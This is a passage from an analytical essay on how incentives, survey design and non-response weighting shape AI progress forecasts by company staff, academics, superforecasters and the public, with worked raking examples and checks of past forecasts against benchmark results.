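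A contest with one prize has the opposite effect. Honest forecasts lean towards the consensus, so a winner near the consensus shares the prize with many others. If the forecaster announces a year slightly further from the consensus than her honest forecast, her chance of being right hardly falls, but she would share the prize with noticeably fewer people. She might therefore announce 2038.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, model forecasters who have the same information and expectations but publish different forecasts, because occasional customers choose whoever did best last time. In the model, the forecasters whose wages depend most on publicity stray furthest from the consensus. Evidence on professional economic forecasters supported this. Those at banks and industrial companies, who presumably needed accuracy more than publicity, stayed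 closest to the consensus.

Marinovic and colleagues fitted their own model to 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. The forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 27%, twice the 13% that honest reporting would require. This suggests that the contest mattered more than the wish to look reliable, but forecasters who sincerely overrate their information would produce the same weights.

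In both theories the errors cancel out on average. Concern for reputation changes how much forecasts vary but gives no reason for them to be too high or too low overall, so by itself it can't explain why company staff expect more than academics. It can still widen a measured gap if economists move their answers closer to those of other economists, and company researchers move theirs closer to their colleagues'. The two sets of answers then overlap less and Cliff's delta rises, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

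A lasting bias in one direction requires a reward for optimism or pessimism itself. Such rewards are best documented among financial analysts. When Marinovic and colleagues add one to their model, the bias grows with the quality of the forecaster's private information and shrinks with the quality of public information. At AI companies, incentives may therefore most distort the public statements of the people with the most valuable knowledge.

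### What LEAP pays for

Grace and colleagues did not tie payment to accuracy in ESPAI, but LEAP does, using proper scoring rules. For probabilities, Murphy and colleagues use squared error, as in the formula above. For percentiles, they use a lopsided penalty. On a 25th percentile, they penalise each unit of overestimation three times as heavily as a unit of underestimation, so a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by giving the 25th percentile she believes.

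Experts are paid mostly for completing surveys rather than for accuracy. They receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive about $83 per survey, and members of the public $8. At the median completion times, this is roughly $227 an hour for experts and $56 for superforecasters. A flat fee gives respondents no reason to distort their answers, but it affects who joins and how hard they work, so part of any difference between the groups could come from their fees.

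The accuracy prizes are additional. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts, which is the contest effect again. A payment that rises steadily with each person's own score avoids this, but it divides the budget into small payments.

Because every LEAP panelist can win prizes, the effect of the prizes can't be measured from the results. To measure it, the organisers would have to vary the reward at random. If half the company employees in a survey got B = $50 and the other half B = $200, and their average answers were 58% and 52%, the formula would give k = $8 and an underlying belief of 50%. A group without a stake should go through the same experiment, because higher pay may change answers simply by making people think harder. No AI survey appears to have tried this.

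### Scoring questions that resolve late

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts on questions that won't resolve for decades, or ever. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to do serious work and reach sensible conclusions, the best strategy is to do the same.

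A test of reciprocal scoring had 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. A random third competed for $100 prizes based on the actual outcomes. Another third competed for the same prizes under reciprocal scoring, which was based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The rest entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. Typical accuracy was almost identical in the first two groups, and both did significantly better than the lottery group. On a stricter measure that used all five percentiles each person gave, scoring against actual outcomes worked slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

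These participants had no special stake and probably little private information, whereas company staff have both. In the shading formula, reciprocal scoring replaces p with m, the median that the forecaster expects from the other group, so her best report becomes m + k/(2B). An engineer who has used an unreleased model, and knows that the other group hasn't, earns more by leaving what she learned out of her forecast. Karger and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest large teams that share information freely. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But team members' chances of learning a trade secret aren't independent, and confidentiality agreements forbid sharing it. Several LEAP panelists already skip questions because they have inside information, so surveys may be losing some of the best-informed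 answers even without reciprocal scoring.

Reciprocal scoring is also poorly suited to studying gaps between groups. Paying company staff to match superforecasters would shrink the gap between their forecasts whatever either group believed, and paying them to match other staff would preserve it. The method can reward shared bias as well, because a forecaster who thinks the reference group is too optimistic would expect to score better by copying its optimism.

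Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, rewards honesty without needing an outcome or an expert panel. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer. Answers score higher if they are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of respondents say they expect AGI by 2035, and everyone had predicted that 25% would. A "yes" answer scores the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.25, or about +0.47, and a "no" scores the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.75, or about −0.22. Respondents also score points for predicting the shares well.

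Honest answers score best because people reasonably treat their own opinion as weak evidence of what others think. Someone who expects AGI by 2035 will therefore usually guess that this view is more common than other people suppose, so it is her best answer. Karger and colleagues cite work in which the method improved honesty in online surveys. They also describe a related method, choice-matching, which scores respondents partly on how well others who chose the same answer predicted the overall distribution of answers.

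The theory assumes that respondents start from similar expectations about how many people hold each view. That may be reasonable within one profession, but company staff and the public could have very different ideas of what "most people" think. Like any payment for honesty, the serum also does not correct sincere mistakes. Murphy and colleagues listed reciprocal scoring and choice-matching as options for LEAP but used neither in the first three waves.

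### Anonymity and disclosure

Scoring raises B, while anonymity lowers k by removing the personal benefits of a convenient answer, such as an employer's approval. An anonymous respondent may still hope to influence the published total.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running economic survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, hides forecasters' names but gives each one a code number so that researchers can follow individual records. Marinovic and colleagues suggest comparing such a survey with one that prints names. They found that the anonymous forecasts were, if anything, more spread out, but couldn't say why. Anonymity may make forecasters more willing to depart from the consensus, or the two panels may contain different people. Forecasters also seem to send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication, which would hide any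 effect of anonymity.

An outside organisation could deal with the difference in panels by randomly splitting one company's staff into two halves. It would tell one half that it will publish each forecast beside the forecaster's name, and promise the other half that nobody at the company will see their answers. If strategic reporting matters, the two halves should give different forecasts. With Anthropic's 1,334 respondents, such an experiment would probably detect a drop of about five points from the 91% who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Identical answers from the two halves would count against strategic reporting, unless the staff distrusted the promise or were repeating a familiar company line. No published AI survey seems to have randomised anonymity.

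Disclosure of holdings doesn't reduce k, but it lets the analyst measure respondents' stakes. "Works at an AI company" covers a founder as well as a contractor who owns no shares. A survey can ask roughly what fraction of a respondent's wealth is in such holdings, and whether she can sell them. If stakes drive forecasts, people with more equity should expect more progress than colleagues with the same job and access.

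Even that comparison can mislead, because early employees tend to hold the most equity and may always have been the most optimistic, having joined when success was least certain. A better comparison would be between people who joined in the same year but received grants of different sizes. Many people won't want to reveal their wealth, so a question about equity should offer broad bands and come at the end of the survey. None of the major AI surveys has published forecasts broken down by holdings.

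### Comparing questions and following people

An analyst who can't run an experiment can compare answers to different questions, looking for the pattern that a stake in the outcomes would produce. LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, included several questions relevant to the interests of company staff. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. Experts also expected people with no more than a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies until 2040.

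The test is whether industry respondents differ more from other experts on these questions than on neutral ones, such as the share of medical papers that mention AI methods. If the delta between industry and academia were 0.30 on valuations and 0.10 on neutral questions, the extra 0.20 might come from a stake. Establishing this would take many questions, because with 70 people in each group, the difference between two independent deltas has a standard error of about 0.14. The institute's summary doesn't split these forecasts by type of expert, so this test has yet to be done.

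Its weakness is that industry staff probably know more about company valuations than about medical papers. It would help to ask the employees of two rival companies to forecast the revenue of both. Better information should make each group's forecasts for its own employer more accurate, but it shouldn't make both groups' forecasts systematically too high. If each group forecasts more revenue for its own company than the rival's staff do, and both of these forecasts turn out too high, loyalty or equity is a more likely explanation than knowledge.

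Following people as they change jobs is the best way to isolate selection. Suppose a professor joins an AI company. If selection explains the gap, her forecasts were already high before she moved. If information explains it, her forecasts should change as she learns what the company knows, and the change should last for a while if she leaves, because she keeps that knowledge. If equity explains it, her forecasts should fall when she sells her shares, even if she stays in the job.

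The analyst must compare a forecaster who changed jobs with colleagues who didn't, since everyone's forecasts change with the news. If hers rise from 30% to 45% while theirs rise from 30% to 38%, the move accounts for at most 7 points. Even those 7 points may not be due to the move if she changed jobs because she had just become more optimistic, so the analyst also needs several surveys from before the move. LEAP is well suited to this because Murphy and colleagues plan to question the same people for at least three years. However, its 339 experts may include too few job changers for a firm result, and no results for job changers have appeared.

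Controlling for usage and expertise is easier, and matching Anthropic's staff with similar American workers was a simple way of doing so. But controls work only where the groups overlap, and hardly anyone outside the leading companies has comparable access to unreleased models. Controls can also remove too much. If optimism leads people to use AI more, comparing only heavy users hides part of the effect of selection.

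Researchers have tested the effect of wording more thoroughly than the other causes. ESPAI assigned question formats at random and found effects larger than most gaps between groups. Surveys could easily add a few borderline cases after the main question and ask whether each would count. If company staff accept a system that needs occasional human help as "able to do the job" and the public doesn't, the two groups may expect the same technology and disagree only about the label.

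### What energy surveys found about affiliation

Energy technology researchers faced a similar problem earlier. Several teams had surveyed different experts about the future cost of nuclear and solar power, using different interview methods and assumptions about research funding. Laura Díaz Anadón, Gregory Nemet, Elena Verdolini and colleagues put the answers on a common scale and used regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

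Their 2013 analysis of three surveys on nuclear power found that industry experts expected costs in 2030 to be 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts expected them to be 14% higher than academics did. The industry estimates were higher even though people who sell a technology may have a reason to call it cheap. Perhaps the industry experts knew more about what goes wrong when companies build reactors, or thought that high estimates would attract public support. The regression separates the effect of affiliation from that of survey design, but it can't show whether the affiliation effect comes from what experts know or from what they stand to gain.

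For solar power, their 2015 analysis of five surveys with 65 experts found no effect of affiliation on the central cost estimates. The interview method did seem to matter, as experts who answered in person gave more optimistic estimates than those who answered online. Someone who compared an in-person survey of industry experts with an online survey of academics could easily have attributed the difference to the experts' employers.

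The same method could work for AI if researchers pooled individual answers from ESPAI, LEAP and other surveys, and included each respondent's employer, the question wording and the survey date. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis. Each survey would also need respondents from different employers. Different organisations polled Anthropic's staff and the public, so a regression on those two polls alone can't separate the effect of working at Anthropic from the effect of the polling method.

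### Superforecasters on their own replacement

Superforecasters have a particular stake in when AI will forecast better than they do. In LEAP's fifth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would overtake them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. If self-interest had dominated, the superforecasters' date should have been the latest of the three, not the earliest.

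The institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on automated forecasting, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to the word. The benchmark compares new AI systems with a score that superforecasters achieved in 2024 on different questions. Many of its questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data helps machines. The organisers also test several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass that score by luck. Many respondents who gave early dates also wrote that the milestone would mean little.

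Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a stake in this argument too. That doesn't make its points about the benchmark wrong, and the institute's own full report includes similar ones. But the episode shows how a stake might affect a forecaster's arguments about a test rather than the date she predicts. A superforecaster can accept an early date for a narrow test and protect her standing by arguing that the test doesn't measure real forecasting skill. She may also be right, since few people know the work better.

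We therefore can't tell from the dates alone whether superforecasters are unusually candid, better informed about the benchmark, or answering a question they consider unimportant. A follow-up survey could ask all three groups when clients will stop paying for human forecasts. That result would directly affect the superforecasters' livelihood, so they would find it much harder to dismiss as unimportant. If they again gave the earliest date, self-interest would be hard to detect in their answers. If they gave the latest date instead, an analyst would have reason to suspect self-interest, though the answer could also reflect their knowing more than most people about what their clients are paying for.

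## Adjusting for who answered the survey

People's stake in AI may influence whether they agree to take a survey, before they make any forecast. An engineer at a leading AI company may ignore the invitation because her employer dislikes outside surveys, while someone who works on AI risk may be glad to receive it. Weighting for representation tries to correct such imbalances by giving more weight to the kinds of people who replied less often. The analyst chooses a target population, compares the respondents with it, chooses which traits to adjust for, calculates the weights and limits the most extreme ones. She should then publish the results with and without the weights.

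### The people LEAP tries to represent

Murphy and colleagues defined LEAP's target population as the 1,773 experts on their first invitation lists. They later invited more people to fill the panel, which brought the total to 4,013. The later invitees' answers count towards the results, but these people don't affect the targets. Otherwise, sending more invitations to start-ups would have changed the population that the panel represents.

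Participation varied a lot by profession. Of the 1,640 people invited as industry experts, 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey, compared with 96 of the 881 policy specialists (11%). The rates for computer scientists and economists were between 8% and 9%.

The table compares the first invitation lists with the people who answered the first wave.

| Characteristic | Invitation lists | Respondents, unweighted | Respondents, weighted |
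|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Has ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Has a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |

The "top AI labs" are the ten organisations behind the 20 models that took the most computing power to train. Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and it has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to human survival. In counting people with ties to the movement, Murphy and colleagues included anyone who had received money from it, anyone whose employer had, and anyone who works mainly on AI safety, so both the 14% and the 28% are upper bounds.

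A trait is worth adjusting for if respondents differ from the target population on it and forecasts vary with it. Gender hardly meets the first condition in LEAP, because men made up 77% of the invitation lists and 78% of respondents. If a trait is unrelated to forecasts, weighting on it makes the results less precise without removing any bias.

The analyst also has to know the trait for people who never replied. Job titles and publication records are usually public, but opinions about AI usually aren't. Ties to effective altruism are especially useful because they are the closest to an opinion of LEAP's traits.

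### Raking and trimming

Murphy and colleagues weighted the experts on eight traits: experience, age, ties to effective altruism, gender, continent, education, category of expertise and employment at a top lab. With the bands they used, these traits can combine in 6,144 ways. With only 339 people on the panel, nearly all of those combinations are empty, so the analyst can't simply match the share of each one.

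Raking avoids the problem because it needs only the total for each trait. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the target for one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all the totals are close to their targets.

Suppose 100 experts answer a survey. Eight work at top labs, and two of them have more than ten years of experience. Among the other 92, 48 have that much experience. The invitation list had 18% lab staff and 56% people with more than ten years of experience. The analyst first multiplies each lab employee's weight by 18/8 and everyone else's by 82/92. This corrects the share of lab staff, but it lowers the share of experienced people, because few of the lab staff are experienced. She therefore raises the weights of experienced people, which pushes the share of lab staff below 18% again, though by less than before.

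| Step | Lab staff | More than ten years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 8.0% | 50.0% |
| Correct lab staff | 18.0% | 47.3% |
| Correct experience | 16.6% | 56.0% |
| Correct lab staff again | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Correct experience again | 17.9% | 56.0% |

After two cycles both totals are almost right. With eight traits it takes longer, and the totals can miss their targets if the analyst stops early or caps the weights. In LEAP, weighting raised the share of people with postgraduate degrees from 77% to 79%, slightly further from its target, but improved the match on most other traits.

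Someone who belongs to several under-represented groups at once can get a very large weight, which makes the result depend heavily on that person's opinion. To limit this, analysts trim the weights, lowering the highest and raising the lowest. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* trimmed the weights for its survey of the American public at about the 1st and 99th percentiles. Trimming makes the estimate more stable but brings back a little of the original imbalance.

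### The arithmetic for lab staff

Correcting only the share of lab staff can more than double their weight in the results. Suppose LEAP had 300 respondents, of whom 24 (8%) worked at top labs, and the target share was 18%. Each of the 24 would get a weight of 18/8, or 2.25, and each of the other 276 would get 82/92, or about 0.89. The lab staff would then count as 54 people, which is 18% of 300.

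Unequal weights make an average less precise, because it relies more heavily on fewer people. The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here the weights add up to 300 and their squares add up to about 341, so the effective sample size is 90,000/341, or 264. That is 88% of the actual sample, and the reduction makes confidence intervals about 7% wider.

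The lab staff's share of the total weight rises by 10 percentage points, so the mean forecast moves by 0.10 times the gap between lab staff's average forecast and everyone else's. If lab staff say 50% on average and the others say 30%, weighting raises the overall mean by only 2 points, from 31.6% to 33.6%.

This helps explain why LEAP's headline results hardly changed. Murphy and colleagues measured the difference between weighted and unweighted medians in standard deviations of the forecasts. Among experts, the typical change was zero in each of the first three waves, and the average change was −0.02 or −0.03. Reducing the weight of people with ties to effective altruism did not meaningfully change the overall results either.

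Two of the corrections may also have partly cancelled out. Weighting raised the share of lab staff by 8 points and lowered the share of people with ties to effective altruism by 16. If both groups gave forecasts 20 points higher than other experts, the first change would add 1.6 points to the mean and the second would subtract 3.2, leaving a net fall of 1.6. (This ignores people who belong to both groups.)

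The zeros slightly understate the effect of weighting. Many forecasters give round numbers, so the median can stay at 20% after weighting even when the balance of opinion on either side has changed. Individual questions could also move more. The largest change among experts was −0.38 standard deviations, in the second wave, which would be nearly 8 percentage points on a question with a standard deviation of 20 points.

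For one of LEAP's targets, Murphy and colleagues gave each of the four expert categories a quarter of the total weight, regardless of non-response. Industry made up 36% of the sampling frame but only 20% of respondents, while policy specialists made up 16% of the frame and 34% of respondents. Equal weighting therefore multiplies the average industry respondent's influence by 1.25 and the average policy specialist's by 0.74. Matching the frame would have required factors of 1.8 and 0.47. Treating the four professions as equally important is reasonable for a panel meant to advise policymakers, but one could also defend other weightings.

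Giving each group of experts an equal share of the total weight affects only the figure for experts as a whole. It multiplies every economist's weight by the same number, which does not change the economists' median, so it has no effect on a comparison between economists and industry staff.

### Economists' forecasts before and after weighting

Weighting made more difference in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Only 3% of the experts contacted for that survey completed it, and the final sample included 69 economists.

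These economists were younger and more often European than the full group invited. Those with more than 20 years of experience made up 57% of the sampling frame but only 26% of the sample, and North Americans made up 55% of the frame but 35% of the sample. The team found this by having an AI agent and human assistants search public information about participants and non-participants.

The team considered eight traits but weighted on only two, years of experience and continent, because the sample was small. They left out traits that overlapped with others and prioritized those on which the sample differed most from the frame. Other imbalances remained, such as the share of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. They made up 11% of the frame, but only two took part, so restoring their share would have given two people 11% of the total weight.

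Adjusting for even the two chosen traits makes the estimates much less precise. Correcting for experience alone reduces the effective sample from 69 to about 46, and correcting for continent as well can only reduce it further. The economist with the largest weight counted 13 times as much as the one with the smallest and supplied 6% of the total weight, compared with 1.4% if all had been weighted equally.

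Weighting did not change the median economist's overall growth forecasts, but it did change the forecasts for a world of rapid AI progress, as these figures for 2050 show.

| Forecast for 2050 under rapid progress | Economists, unweighted | Economists, weighted | AI experts, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 4.0% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 58% | 55% | 54% |

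Weighting lowered the economists' forecasts for both growth and the labour force. This widened the gap between their growth forecasts and those of the AI experts from 1.3 points to 1.8, but shrank the gap in labour force forecasts from 4 points to 1. The two groups' labour force forecasts are therefore close only after weighting.

As the survey team points out, these changes are small compared with the forecasters' own uncertainty, but so are most of the gaps between groups. If the researchers had also been able to weight the AI experts, the gaps might have widened or narrowed again.

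The team left the other groups unweighted because their samples were smaller, and advises readers to treat those results as describing only the people recruited. This seems sensible for the small groups of industry and policy professionals. But sample size doesn't explain why the public's answers are also unweighted, since the public was the largest group. The team plans to weight those answers later.

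Analysts comparing groups can prevent some confusion by publishing every gap both weighted and unweighted, with each group's effective sample size and largest weight. A gap that appears in only one version deserves little confidence until someone finds out which respondents produce it.

### Response rates and critics of ESPAI

ESPAI's organisers put more effort into preventing non-response bias than into correcting it. In 2023 Grace and colleagues described the topic to potential respondents only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong opinions about risk would have less reason to join or stay away. They first offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The payment raised the response rate substantially, so they offered it to everyone.

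After the survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. Grace and colleagues used these comparisons to look for bias, but didn't use them to calculate weights.

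A rough calculation suggests that weighting for region would have changed little. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. If they made up 40% of respondents but 48% of the people invited, weighting them up to 48% would make the overall date earlier by 0.08 × 11, or just under a year. Correcting for industry wouldn't change the median estimate of extinction risk much, since respondents in industry and academia gave the same median.

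Critics worried more that people's opinions affected whether they responded. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, says that he read the questions and declined to take part because many of them seemed to assume an existential threat. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored her invitation, but only because she generally doesn't answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that the survey would therefore draw more junior people and more people who are eager to be heard. Highly cited researchers did respond at a lower rate, which supports her guess about junior people.

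Mitchell also objected that ESPAI left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Neither weights nor a higher response rate could fix this gap in the sampling frame. The organisers had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, partly to answer earlier complaints about its size, but they included neither of the ethics conferences she named.

In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, responded to its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* by arguing that a 15% response rate is normal or high for such a survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but lower rates for larger invitation lists, with about 10% expected for lists of more than 20,000 people. This answers the complaint that ESPAI's response rate was unusually low, but it doesn't show that the people who replied are typical.

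Grace had a better answer to the suspicion that sceptics gave up at the extinction questions. About 95% of people who answered anything reached the end of the survey, and about 95% of respondents answered the second set of extinction questions. Even if the missing people were all the least worried, the true median would be the current 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

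She conceded that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but thought there were too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were among the 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, removing them would not bring the median below 5%, because about 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least that probability.

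A more general tendency for worried people to respond could have a larger effect. If 17.5% of researchers who give at least 5% responded, and 12.5% of the others did, the overall response rate would still be about 15%, but only about half of everyone invited would give at least 5%. The figures for industry and for women show that differences of this size are common. The median of 5% is therefore less certain than Grace suggests. But even if worried researchers were twice as likely to respond, about 41% of everyone invited would still give at least 5%.

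There is some evidence against such a large effect. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median, and concern about AI probably didn't persuade many of them to take part. The invitation also gave most people few clues about the questions. But about 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none, and some of them may have reacted as Dietterich did.

AI Impacts acknowledges that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50. If the organisers offered the higher payment to a random part of the list and raised that group's response rate to 40%, they could compare its answers with those from the rest of the list. Similar answers would suggest that reluctant researchers think much like willing ones, while a large difference would show the direction and rough size of the ordinary survey's bias.

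### Pew's unweighted experts

Pew Research Center faced the same problem when it surveyed American AI experts in 2024. It compiled a list of 8,377 authors and presenters from 21 conferences, including the two ethics conferences that Mitchell said were missing from ESPAI, and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. It received 1,013 usable responses, about 13% of the people emailed.

A trial mailing produced very few replies, so the researchers rewrote the invitation to be more appealing and to stress the topic's importance. They also tested a $25 payment before offering it generally. ESPAI's organisers had deliberately kept their topic vague. Stressing the topic may persuade more people to respond, but it probably works best on those who already find the topic important.

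The researchers reported the experts' answers unweighted. Brian Kennedy, a senior researcher at Pew Research Center, says in its *Q&A* that the sample doesn't represent all AI experts, because no definitive source shows who they are. Government statistics do provide reliable totals for the American public's age, education and other traits, so the public's answers can be weighted to match. But weighting makes the results less precise. The margin of error for the 5,410 members of the public was 1.6 percentage points, which is what about 3,750 equally weighted people would give.

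The experts' margin of error, 3.1 points, covers only the chance variation expected in a random sample of that size. An imbalance in who replied could add further error. In Pew Research Center's results, 56% of experts were positive about AI's effect on the country, with 63% of men and 36% of women holding that view. These figures imply that roughly 26% of the respondents were women. If women were only 66% as likely to respond as the average person invited, as in ESPAI, they would make up about 39% of those invited. Weighting the responses to match that share would lower the 56% to about 52%. This correction is larger than the margin of error but would remove only a small part of the 39-point gap between the experts and the public.

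An analyst could make this correction by weighting the sample to match the conference list, much as Murphy and colleagues weighted theirs to match their invitation lists. The results would then represent the people who appeared at those 21 conferences, not AI experts in general.

### What the weights leave out

Weighting works only if, within each group the analyst defined, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Suppose a survey invites 100 employees of top labs, and 40 of them expect a breakthrough by 2030. If 20% of those 40 reply, and 10% of the other 60, the survey gets 14 answers, 8 of which (57%) predict a breakthrough. Giving all 14 people a weight of 2.25 restores the lab staff's influence on the total, but the share of them predicting a breakthrough stays at 57% when it should be 40%. If the lab staff were more optimistic than everyone else to begin with, weighting would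 give this exaggeration more influence on the total.

LEAP's weighting for ties to effective altruism reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Many people worry about AI without any tie to the movement, and others have one only because of who funds their employer. The weighting also treats everyone with a tie alike, so it can't correct the results if the most worried among them were the most likely to join the panel.

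LEAP's public sample has a similar weakness. Murphy and colleagues weighted it on age, gender, race or ethnicity, income, education and political party. They also recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree, which is better than giving very large weights to the few they already had. But most of the sample had taken part in earlier, demanding forecasting projects, and the weights can't adjust for how much people enjoy such work because no census measures it.

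Even if a weighted sample of experts perfectly matches the target population, that target may be the wrong one. The 18% target for lab staff depends partly on how many people the researchers decided to invite. For each of two rankings of AI developers, they aimed for 10 people from each of the top five organisations and 6 from each of the next ten. Doubling those numbers would have raised the target for lab staff without any change in where experts work. ESPAI's population is authors at six publication venues, and Pew's also includes people who spoke at business events, so a weighted result from one of these surveys doesn't describe the population of another.

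Making a survey more representative does not remove respondents' stake in the answers. If every employee of an AI company responded, there would be no non-response bias, but those who owned shares would still have a financial interest. In LEAP, weighting for representation raised lab staff from 8% to 16% of the panel. That brings the panel closer to the experts whom Murphy and colleagues set out to describe, but it also gives more influence to people who may profit if others believe their forecasts.

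## Checking each group's forecasts against what happened

Even a perfectly representative sample of a field can be wrong about the future. Several sets of AI forecasts have now passed their deadlines, and AI has reached milestones in others earlier than predicted, so analysts can start to compare the groups' accuracy as well as their opinions.

### Fair comparisons

To compare groups' accuracy fairly, we need their forecasts on the same questions at the same time. Forecasts about FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days, show why. LEAP's median expert expected the best AI model to solve 31% of the problems by the end of 2025. In AI Digest's survey, the median answer for the same date was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 AI Digest respondents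 as mostly junior, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their closer forecast doesn't by itself show that enthusiasts forecast better than established experts.

But AI Digest's respondents answered around the end of 2024, when OpenAI had just reported a score of 24%. LEAP's experts answered in mid-2025 and saw a score of 19%, the best result in Epoch AI's tests that April. From those starting points, the AI Digest median implies a rise of 16 points in about 12 months, and the LEAP median implies a rise of 12 points in about eight and a half months. Both rates are roughly 1.4 points a month, so the different starting scores could explain most of the difference in accuracy.

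An analyst should also report the size of a group's errors separately from their direction. AI Digest's survey covered four benchmarks that are scored in percentages:

| Benchmark, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | −20.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
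| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |

The average error is 10.1 points if the signs are ignored. With the signs it is −6.6 points, so the forecasts were too low on average. Large errors can cancel out in the signed average: a group that is 10 points too high as often as it is 10 points too low would have a signed average of zero.

Whether a group's forecasts are too high or too low can depend on the subject. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' sales, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, when the figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public worry about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

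Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters look too cautious, because only forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong early. If AI passes someone's predicted 2030 benchmark score in 2026, her forecast is already too low, but nobody can show that a forecast is too high until 2030. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's August check of ten predictions for that year, found that AI had already disproved the prediction that it wouldn't play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old. Predictions that AI would do something by December couldn't yet be disproved. Analysts should therefore count forecasts that are past their deadline separately from those that AI has overtaken early.

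Anyone comparing the groups' forecasts should choose the questions and scoring rules before they know the results. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* recommends registering forecasts in advance, which prevents anyone from picking out the successful ones afterwards.

### The 2022 tournament

The longest-running comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Superforecasters in the tournament saw far less risk of human extinction from AI than specialists did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

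Four of these concerned AI's performance on specific tests. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
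| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. On each of the four questions, experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But they weren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised all four results. The evidence therefore favours the experts' view by much less than 65 to 1, perhaps by little more than the ratio for a single question.

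Across all subjects, experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The experts' advantage on AI didn't carry over to the climate questions, where they overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

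In both fields, the specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. We would see this pattern if specialists always expected their own technology to advance quickly, whether because they have a stake in it, because of selection into the field, or for some other reason. With so few questions, it could also be a coincidence.

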